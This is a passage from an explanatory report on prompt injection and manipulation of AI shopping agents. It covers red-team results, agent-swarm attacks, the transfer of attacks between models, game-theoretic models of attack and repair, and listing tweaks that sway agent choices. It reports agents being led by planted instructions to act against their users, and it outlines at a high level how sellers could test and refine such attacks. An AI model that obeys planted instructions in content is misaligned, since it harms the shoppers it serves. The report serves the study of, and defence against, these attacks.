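| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts, because a manipulator who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but a low success rate per attempt is still a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

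The last two rows also show that the measured improvement depends on who writes the attacks. The success rate of GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI uses in training, fell by a factor of 18 from Sol to Astra. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, found a drop by a factor of three using 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions, some of which aimed at unauthorised payments. Converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt, again assuming independence, raises the factor only to about 3.5. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to attacks from other sources, but much of it may be specific to GPT-Red.

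Wallace and colleagues found a similar limit in deliberately hard tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half for testing. They also held out some sets of tasks and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, although one was initially marked as a success by mistake.

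### When repeated repair is enough

A falling failure rate does not show whether the process would ever finish. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out the conditions under which it would. They start with a fixed attack surface, meaning the set of all inputs through which someone could attack the system, and suppose that it contains N possible attacks. They then make three assumptions:

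- Discovery: in every round of testing, the provider has at least a probability e of finding each attack that still works.
- Effective repair: the provider repairs every attack it finds before the next round.
- Retention: no later update undoes an earlier repair.

The result follows in two steps. A given attack escapes discovery in one round with a probability of at most 1 − e, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which gives

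P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − e)^t.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the provider eventually repairs everything. The proof does not require the attacks or the rounds to be independent.

If there are 10,000 possible attacks and the provider has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, it needs 1,375 rounds to reduce the chance that any attack remains to 1% or less. This comes from solving 10,000 × 0.99^t = 0.01. Majumdar and Chavan's simpler formula, ln(N/0.01)/e, where N is the number of attacks and e is the chance of finding each one per round, gives a slightly more cautious 1,382.

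| Rounds | Expected number of attacks remaining, at most | Chance that any remain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 3,660 | 100% |
| 500 | 66 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 1,375 | 0.01 | 1% |

The provider makes most of the repairs early and spends the second half of the time looking for the last ten or so attacks. Increasing the number of attacks tenfold adds only about 230 rounds. The chance of finding each attack matters far more, since halving it to 0.5% roughly doubles the time, to 2,757 rounds. If the attacks are so obscure that this chance is 0.01%, the search takes about 138,000 rounds.

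Completing 1,382 rounds takes almost four years at one round a day, but about eight weeks at one an hour. Automated red-teaming finds weaknesses faster, but the provider still has to retrain, test and release a model before the repairs reach users.

Repairs help much more if each one blocks a whole family of similar attacks, rather than a single attack as assumed so far. Suppose that testing now picks one of the 10,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack it was made for, finding and repairing them all takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 families of 100, and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 520. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on whether repairing a model against one attack also teaches it to resist similar ones.

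### An attack surface that grows

New features give attackers new openings. For example, an agent that can read longer documents is exposed to attacks too long to fit in shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan extend their theorem to an attack surface that keeps growing in this way, but the conclusion is weaker. If the provider has some lasting probability of finding each attack once it becomes possible, and the other two assumptions hold, it eventually repairs each attack for good, though there may never be a moment when it has repaired all of them.

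A simple example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose there are infinitely many possible attacks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the provider blocks attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second, and so on. Every attack is eventually blocked, with attack 500 blocked from round 500 onwards, but infinitely many attacks remain after each round.

If new attacks become possible at a steady rate, the number of open attacks can level off. Suppose new features make five new attacks possible each round, and the provider has a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. The backlog settles at 500, where the provider repairs five attacks a round, as many as arrive. Each attack stays open for 100 rounds on average. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the backlog, and doubling the pace of new features doubles it. The arms race would then be stable in the sense of bounded loss,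 provided manipulators cannot do too much damage with the attacks open at any time.

That last condition is demanding. The theorem is about the number of attacks rather than the losses users suffer. An attacker needs only one attack that works, not a representative sample of the backlog, and a single open attack can do a lot of harm if many people exploit it.

### When deterring attack is worth its cost

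A provider might not need to close every weakness if attackers no longer profit from looking for them. Majumdar and Chavan study this possibility in a Stackelberg game in which the provider moves first. The provider pays for the speed at which it finds weaknesses before anyone exploits them (m) and the speed at which it repairs those already being exploited (u). The attacker sees both speeds and decides how much effort (a) to put into searching.

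The two sides then race to find the weakness. In the numerical example from the paper, the attacker wins with probability a/(a + m), gains 4 for each unit of time that the exploit works, and pays 1 for each unit of effort. A successful exploit lasts 1/u on average, so the attacker's expected profit is

(4/u) × a/(a + m) − a.

If m and u both equal 1, the attacker's best choice is a = 1, and half of all opportunities end in a successful attack. The provider loses 8 per unit of time while an exploit works, so its expected loss is 4 per opportunity.

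The attacker gives up when even the first small amount of effort costs more than it earns. Each unit of that effort earns 4/(m × u) and costs 1, so the provider deters attacks when m × u is at least 4. The provider can reach that level by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. If attacking cost half as much, m × u would have to reach 8.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on what the two speeds cost. The table applies the paper's formulas to three sets of prices. Total cost includes the provider's investment and its remaining losses.

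| Price per unit of discovery speed, repair speed | Provider's cheapest policy | Total cost | Cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Deter all attacks | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5, 2 | Invest a little and let a third of opportunities end in a successful attack | 3.03 | 3.43 |
| 2, 6 | Invest nothing extra and let half of them end that way | 4.00 | 5.86 |

In this example, deterrence is the cheapest policy only if a unit of discovery speed costs at most 1 or a unit of repair speed costs at most 0.25. If both cost more, the provider does better to tolerate some successful attacks, even though it could afford to deter them all. More generally, deterrence is easier to justify when the provider has a lot to lose, attacking is expensive and the attacker's prize is small.

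As in the inspection game, the outcome depends on who bears the loss. If customers bore half of it, the provider would lose 4 per unit of time instead of 8. At prices of 1 and 1, the provider would then no longer deter attacks, and 36% of opportunities would end in a successful attack.

Faster repair can reduce harm even if it doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks. In one of the paper's comparisons, attacks succeed 58% of the time whether or not the provider can invest in repair, but the average time spent compromised falls from 0.58 to 0.25 units per opportunity if it can. For a shopping agent, quick repair would limit how many buyers a planted instruction misleads, but it would not recover money the agent had already paid out.

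These numbers are illustrative. The game also has only one attacker and one weakness, and both sides know the payoffs. In a real market, one planted instruction could reach thousands of shoppers, and the first successful attacker may share the method.

### Do the assumptions hold for real models?

Discovery is the hardest of the three assumptions to check, because nobody has a list of the attacks that testing has missed. GPT-Red clearly finds many attacks, but it searches only where its designers directed it. In training it could usually change either one tool response, such as a web page, or a small set of files, whereas a manipulator might control a product page, several reviews and a forum thread. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns of conversation. If testing has no chance of finding a particular attack, the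 theorem's guarantee does not cover that attack, however many rounds the provider runs.

The same goes for persuasive manipulation, which contains no planted instruction for a model to learn to ignore. Making an agent prefer a worse product is a different problem from the indirect attacks that Wallace and colleagues give as examples, which aim to steal data, run untrusted code or destroy files.

Majumdar and Chavan also show that the result still holds if the chance of finding an attack falls from round to round, as long as the chances add up to infinity. If a provider's chances of finding a particular attack are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is certain to find it eventually. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that it never will. A provider that keeps cutting its testing because recent rounds found little could move from the first case to the second.

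Weaknesses become harder to find as models get stronger, because an attacker model that succeeds in 0.21% of attempts has few successes to learn from. OpenAI expects to overcome this by training each new attacker against its latest, more robust model, which should make the attacker stronger too.

OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents that can now pay through ChatGPT Wallet, show that weaknesses may remain even when no automated attack succeeds. A version of GPT-Red sent dots 16,600 malicious emails without success. In a separate test, it refined its attacks over 100 chains of attempts, and none succeeded. Even if the chains were independent, 100 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when dots must ask the user,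 and launched dots while it was still working on other known vulnerabilities.

Effective repair holds only in part. Training made the attack class that once succeeded more than 95% of the time much less successful, but it still works occasionally against GPT-5.6 Sol. The theorem can accommodate this in two ways. The provider can count an attack as repaired once its success rate falls below a chosen limit, but must then test each repair many times, because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. Or the provider can allow for repairs that sometimes fail. If half of them fail, the 1,375 rounds become 2,757, provided that the failed repairs do no damage elsewhere.

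The evidence on families of attacks is also mixed. GPT-5.6 resisted many attacks unlike those in its training, so its repairs generalise. But in the hardest of those tests, almost half the attacks still got through, which suggests that a typical repair covers only part of a family. The real number of rounds would then lie between the extremes of 520 and 98,000.

A model may also lose protections it already has, since retraining can unintentionally change its behaviour. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's earlier safety training. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the August update, gives a better result for prompt injection. Across four versions, ChatGPT models resisted between 99.8% and 100% of a set of known attacks through connected apps. However, one kind of protection can weaken while another remains strong. In the same update, the score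 on a test of conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, although OpenAI had not seen more undesirable responses in trials with users.

Providers can guard against this by repeating old tests after each update. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But OpenAI has stopped publishing results for the two sets of known prompt injections in the first rows of the earlier table, saying that recent models have saturated them. Dropping saturated tests is reasonable for measuring progress, but it leaves outsiders with one less way to check whether old repairs still hold.

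Majumdar and Chavan propose a stricter check for filters. The provider keeps a growing library of past attacks and another of harmless text, and releases an updated filter only if it blocks everything in the first library and nothing in the second. The harmless library stops a provider from passing the check by blocking everything. They built a small working version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But the check covers only the text in the libraries, so a reworded attack could still get through unless the provider can show that the repair covers the whole family of similar attacks.

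## How attackers adapt, and what stronger models change

Attackers who fail usually try something else, and the AI models that help a provider find weaknesses can also help attackers find them. The argument that defence cannot keep pace rests on these two facts.

### Why good test scores go out of date

Early tests of prompt injection used static attacks, which testers wrote in advance and never revised. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 almost none of these attacks still worked on the leading models.

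A few months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that those scores could mean little. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had been published with attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

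Two of the defences rely on emphasis. Spotlighting marks the trusted text so that the model gives it more weight, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that learned from failed attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a contest, more than 500 human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

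Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. They consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a cluster of graphics chips 24 hours. A seller deciding whether to cheat also cares about the cost, so their result doesn't show whether such attacks would be profitable.

The major providers' models resisted human attackers much better, but attacks succeeded against all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%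 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that worked through tools, as many shopping agents do, were easier to fool than those that wrote software. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that such comparisons can help people choose a model for their agents.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could reuse a method that had worked, so the steady growth does not necessarily mean they kept finding new weaknesses. But they showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, even against the most robust models.

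By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted nearly all the attacks in this test too. Kurakin and colleagues report that some Gemini and Claude models now fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks from the competition. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time on a later version of the test.

Such scores can change when the test changes. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a July result of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed some test conditions, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

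A stronger attacker makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan, the firm that ran the competition, trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. In 2026 it built a stronger version by training the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the share of attempts that succeeded. The last column shows the results with a filter on outside content added.

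| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The same model, Opus 5, resisted nearly every attempt in one test but fewer than one in ten in the other. The filter helps a great deal against any single attempt, but less against an attacker who keeps trying. With the filter on, the stronger attacker still beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without it.

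Outside researchers have also successfully attacked agents that people were already using. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude's extension for Chrome.

### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in November 2026 whether near-perfect scores meant that prompt injection was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user, with tools from 53 areas of life, including shopping, price comparison, product reviews and payments. In each scenario, the attacker controls part of the last tool's output and tries to make the agent use another tool for something the user never requested. In one, the user wants a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure readings.

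Most earlier tests gave the attacker an obviously malicious goal. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it would follow that stranger's instructions on another matter. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals, which test whether the model can tell the user's instructions from everyone else's. This makes the study more relevant to shopping than its odd examples suggest, because adding one dehumidifier to the cart instead of another also looks harmless.

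The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, that share notes and can see one another's best results. Each agent can test 20 drafts on the defending model, which gives the group 320 tries per scenario. A try succeeds only if it makes the defender use the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details. The researchers switched off the filters and other defences that Google places around its models and hid the defender's reasoning from the attacker.

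The strongest model in the study was Gemini 4 Argon. When it served as both attacker and defender, the defender resisted for 150 tries in 87 of the 100 scenarios and for all 320 tries in 66. The attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and in 21 more in the remaining 170, so its successes were not slowing down. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for all 320 tries in only 10 scenarios. Each of the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in one.

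These figures describe the bare models, not the products people use. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's outside defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from an older set. Their attacker, this time running on the open-weight model GLM-5.3, succeeded in six within 25 tries. The only earlier adaptive attack they could reproduce succeeded in two.

### Newer attackers against older defenders

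Kurakin and colleagues also had each Gemini model attack all the others. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each defending model withstood 150 attempts.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
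| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Google's models have become much better at resisting a fixed attacker. When Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked, it beat its own generation in 83 scenarios but never beat Argon. But a fixed defender does much worse when the attacker is stronger. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time against a copy of itself and 34% against Argon.

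Pairing each Gemini model with itself gives 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%, from oldest to newest, so the newest model was the best at resisting an attacker of its own generation. This does not fit well with the claim that attacks are simply improving faster than defences. The figures do support the narrower worry that a model becomes less safe after its release, without changing, as better attackers appear.

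Small differences in the table mean little, since different parts of the study give 11% and 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. The jump to Argon may also be partly due to model size, because Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. Nobody yet knows how Argon would fare against its successor.

If each release strengthens both attackers and defenders, the provider has a head start. It gets the new model first and can use it to find and repair weaknesses before release, much as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But the repairs protect only the agents that receive them, and a shop or software company may keep an older model because it is cheaper or because switching means testing everything again.

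Suppose that four-fifths of shopping agents run on Argon, the rest run on the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, and an attacker with Argon's abilities has 150 tries at each scenario. By the figures above, the attacker breaks 13% of scenarios on Argon and 66% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about 24% overall. The fifth of agents running the older model accounts for more than half of the failures. A seller does not need to know which shoppers have the older model, because the same product page reaches all of them.

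Anthropic's tests show how an old model can weaken a new product. When a filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, Anthropic passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the coding test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker. Every successful attack in that test came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself succeeded. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the filter sent the older model the requests that looked most dangerous. Fable 5.1 is not immune. In a separate browser test with the prompt-injection safeguards off, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve a fallback to the older model.

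Attackers also gain from experience. In most of the DeepMind tests, the attacking agents could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues also tested Argon starting with no record of past attacks. When Argon could add each success to its record, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when Argon could not. A criminal group that attacks the same model every day would accumulate experience in this way. The provider can make that experience less useful by changing the model, which is another reason to update often.

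### How attacks spread from one model to another

An attack that beats one model may also beat others. After the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that was among the easiest to fool, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

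An attacker with the resources for a long search does best to target the strongest model, because attacks that work on it will probably work on others. One participant's family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This kind of skill seems to be rare, but a single attacker's discovery can do a lot of damage if they publish or sell it.

The same pattern limits what an attacker can learn in private. Practising on a downloaded model costs little and leaves no record with any provider, but the Qwen results suggest that most attacks developed this way would fail against the best commercial agents. Practising on an older model from the same provider may work better. Gray Swan trained its original attacker on earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Opus 5, and it succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios. Keeping old models in service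 may therefore help attackers develop attacks that work on newer ones.

Defenders can also make use of attacks that work on more than one model. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models and on open-weight ones. A developer that learns of an attack on a robust model could test weaker models for the same flaw before a manipulator attacks them.

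### Open weights

Open-weight models did badly as defenders in the DeepMind study. They resisted for 150 tries in 1% to 5% of scenarios against Argon and in no more than 9% against any Gemini attacker. A shopper who builds a personal agent on one of these models doesn't have to rely on a platform to act in the shopper's interest, but gets an agent that is much easier to fool. The model's developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so each owner has to install a newer version.

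Open-weight models came closer to the commercial ones as attackers. Within 150 tries, Kimi K3 broke 91% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Argon broke 97%. Against Argon, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke none. A provider can close the account of a customer who uses its model to attack others, but nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded model. If a future open-weight model attacks as well as Argon, no provider will be able to block people from using it against commercial agents that are safe enough today.

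### Does capability favour attack?

More capable models are not reliably harder to fool. In the competition, models that scored higher on a test of advanced science were only slightly more robust, and the link could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable they are.

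In contrast, generally more capable models may be better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues compared how well five models attacked with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Models with higher scores were mostly better attackers. Argon scored 87% and was the best attacker, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22% and was the worst at attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and Argon's lead accounts for much of the pattern.

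If the pattern holds, each new model gives attackers a better tool, while defenders have to spend money to make each one robust. The leading providers have been spending that money, which would explain why Argon resists manipulation so well and capable open-weight models resist it so badly.

### A theoretical case for the attacker

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect attackers to win. Its game concerns jailbreaks, but the same logic could apply to planted instructions. The attacker has a forbidden goal and can combine several skills to disguise it. The defender has limited effort to divide among all the combinations. The defender detects a combination every time if it spends one unit of effort on it, and half the time if it spends half a unit.

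The attacker knows the detection rates and uses the combination with the lowest one. Any neglected combination is therefore an open door, and the defender's best plan is to spread its effort evenly. If the budget is c and there are M combinations, the defender detects a share c/M of the attacks, so

chance that the attack succeeds = 1 − c/M.

M grows very quickly as the attacker combines more skills. The table uses 30 skills and a budget of 10, as in a simulation by Wu and colleagues, but one goal instead of their six.

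| Skills combined | Possible combinations | Attacks detected | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 435 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

To detect a third of the attacks that combine three skills, the defender would need about 135 times its original budget. Attacks are also harder to detect when the attacker has more possible goals. If the attacker has six equally likely goals, the defender detects fewer than 6% of attacks even when they use only one skill.

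Much of this result comes from the assumption that effort on one combination gives no protection against any other. If each unit of effort also protected equally well against 19 similar combinations, the defender would detect 46% rather than 2.3% of attacks that combine two skills. As in Majumdar and Chavan's theorem, much depends on how well a repair also protects against similar attacks.

Wu and colleagues also assume at first that a disguised attack is as useful to the attacker as a plain one. In a more realistic version of the game, each added skill garbles the result a little, so beyond some point more disguise stops helping the attacker. The defender can then concentrate on attacks of moderate complexity. But each additional unit of the defender's budget still adds at most as much protection as the one before.

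Their own experiment shows a much smaller advantage than the simple formula predicts. Attacks that used the best of ten single skills succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-3.5, an old model, with filters on both the prompt and the response. Combining two skills, which gives 45 possible pairs, raised the rate to 50%. The formula predicts about 88% if the budget stayed the same and no protection carried over.

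Wu and colleagues propose that the defender mislead the attacker by faking a weak point. The system appears to accept a forbidden request but gives a harmless, useless answer. The attacker thinks the method works and keeps using it, and the defender concentrates its effort there. In the single-goal example, this would reduce the attacker's success to zero. It would be harder in a shop, because a seller who wants an agent to buy a product can check whether an order arrives.

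Results of this kind don't prove that prompt injection is unbeatable. The security expert Schneier writes that it can't be prevented in general, although providers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader of his post objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks. The reader argued that a different design might not confuse trusted and untrusted text, even if current models always do to some extent.

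### What an attack costs outside the laboratory

Providers reply that real attackers work under worse conditions than in these tests. In a June 2025 post, Google argued that layers of defence push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot. Anthropic makes a similar point about Gray Swan's attacker, which trains on the test's own scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

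The competition also gave attackers an advantage. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The DeepMind attackers received partial scores for near misses, whereas a seller usually sees only whether an agent bought the product.

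As in OpenAI's tests, attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, 200 attempts per scenario broke Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 scenarios.

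The browser test is closer to shopping, and its result looks better still. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, each attempted ten times. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them to get past the new safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores on this kind of test often failed once the attacker adapted.

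Anthropic's argument about unknown targets is also weaker for shopping agents than for a company's private software. Anyone can sign up for a consumer agent, send it to a page and watch what it does. A seller could test hundreds of drafts of a page this way before a real shopper saw any. The provider might notice an account that keeps visiting slightly different versions of one page, but a careful seller could spread the tests over many accounts.

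Attempts on real shoppers are riskier for the seller. If each one carries a 2% chance that somebody notices and removes the listing, a seller has a 74% chance of getting through 15 attempts undetected but only a 5% chance of getting through 150. Detection at this rate requires the provider to record the attacks its agent ignores and report them to the marketplace. If the agent only ignores a planted instruction, it protects that shopper, but the seller can try again.

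Attempts also cost money, but the seller pays for the search once and can profit from every later sale. Suppose each attempt costs $1, the seller needs 320 attempts, and a successful manipulation earns an extra $10 per order, as in the inspection game. The seller recovers the cost after 32 orders. Agents now place roughly 0.05% of orders, so a listing with 1,000 orders a day would receive about one agent order every two days and take two months to break even. The seller would lose money if the provider repaired the weakness within a few weeks. If agents placed a tenth of all orders, the same listing would break even in about eight hours.

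## Persuasive and false listings: how agents respond and what filters can catch

A shopping agent should always ignore instructions planted in a product page. Product claims are harder to deal with, because the agent has to act on what sellers write. Suppose ten dehumidifiers claim to run at 35 decibels and one of the claims is false. If the agent believes them all, it will be wrong about one, but it can't disregard them all and still look for a quiet machine. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help it find the false claim.

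Model providers need to know how much a seller's text can shift an agent's choice, and whether a filter can detect text that shifts it unfairly.

### Which details change an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what agents respond to. The agent sees eight products copied from Amazon, in two rows of four, and picks one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored". Because they assigned these changes at random, the effects they measured don't depend on some products being better than others.

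They then gave each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)].

With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being picked by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. If the model would otherwise pick the product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), it picks the product 24% of the time with the badge.

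The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
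| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

These models date from 2025 and providers have since released better ones, so the exact figures are out of date. The agents preferred cheap, well-reviewed products and were slightly less likely to choose advertised ones. These preferences are sensible, but sellers can still exploit them. An extra 0.1 stars helped a product more than a 10% price cut did, and Allouah and colleagues calculate that it would let the seller charge about a quarter more with Gemini, a third more with Claude and two-thirds more with GPT-4.1 without losing sales. A seller with 100 reviews averaging 4.4 stars needs only 20 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5, and doesn't have to change the product description.

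Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to pick it. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected its choices when it received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Commerce protocols deliver product data in much the same way, so they probably don't remove these biases.

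MIT Media Lab found a similar pattern in more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents, using a tool called ABxLab that alters the pages of existing websites. Order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges largely determined what the agents chose, and the agents tended to follow simple rules that failed easily.

Models also disagree with one another. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times in total and never agreed on the top one. An update can also change a single model's preferences. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row in ACES to favouring the top. A seller who tunes a listing to one model may therefore have to start again after the next update. Honest sellers can also lose sales overnight because of these changes, without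 any manipulation.

### What a rewritten description can gain

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by changing only a product's description. They recorded an agent's choices over 200 trials, picked one product at random, and gave a second AI model that product's features and its competitors' sales shares. The second model rewrote the description to appeal to the shopping agent, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

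The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of product category and model. In the other six, the gain ranged from 9 to nearly 24 points.

A real seller can try several descriptions and keep the best. If every new draft had the same one-in-four chance of a large gain, four drafts would give the seller a 68% chance of at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because some products may have no winning description.

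Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of rewriting in *E-GEO*. They collected 13,746 detailed shopping requests based on posts from a Reddit forum about durable products, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. Five language models ranked the listings before and after another model rewrote one of them. The rewriting model had to keep to the facts and could not see the shopper's request, since a real seller doesn't know what the next customer will ask for.

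Asking a chatbot to rewrite a product's description so that it ranks higher had mixed results. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a product up by just under 0.6 places on average, while rewrites by GPT-4o-mini moved it down by about 0.4. GPT-4.1 then rewrote descriptions using fifteen common GEO recipes, such as adopting an authoritative tone or adding a list of frequently asked questions. Only four matched or beat the simple request, and the best gained 0.14 places.

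An automated search did much better than any of the recipes. It tested a set of rewriting instructions on all five ranking models, had another model revise the instructions based on the results, and repeated the process. Searches that began from different recipes arrived at similar instructions, which worked across products and models. Sellers' ignorance therefore protects providers somewhat less. Models may choose different products, as they did in ACES and Manic's test, but they seem to be swayed by some of the same kinds of writing.

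### False claims and fake deals

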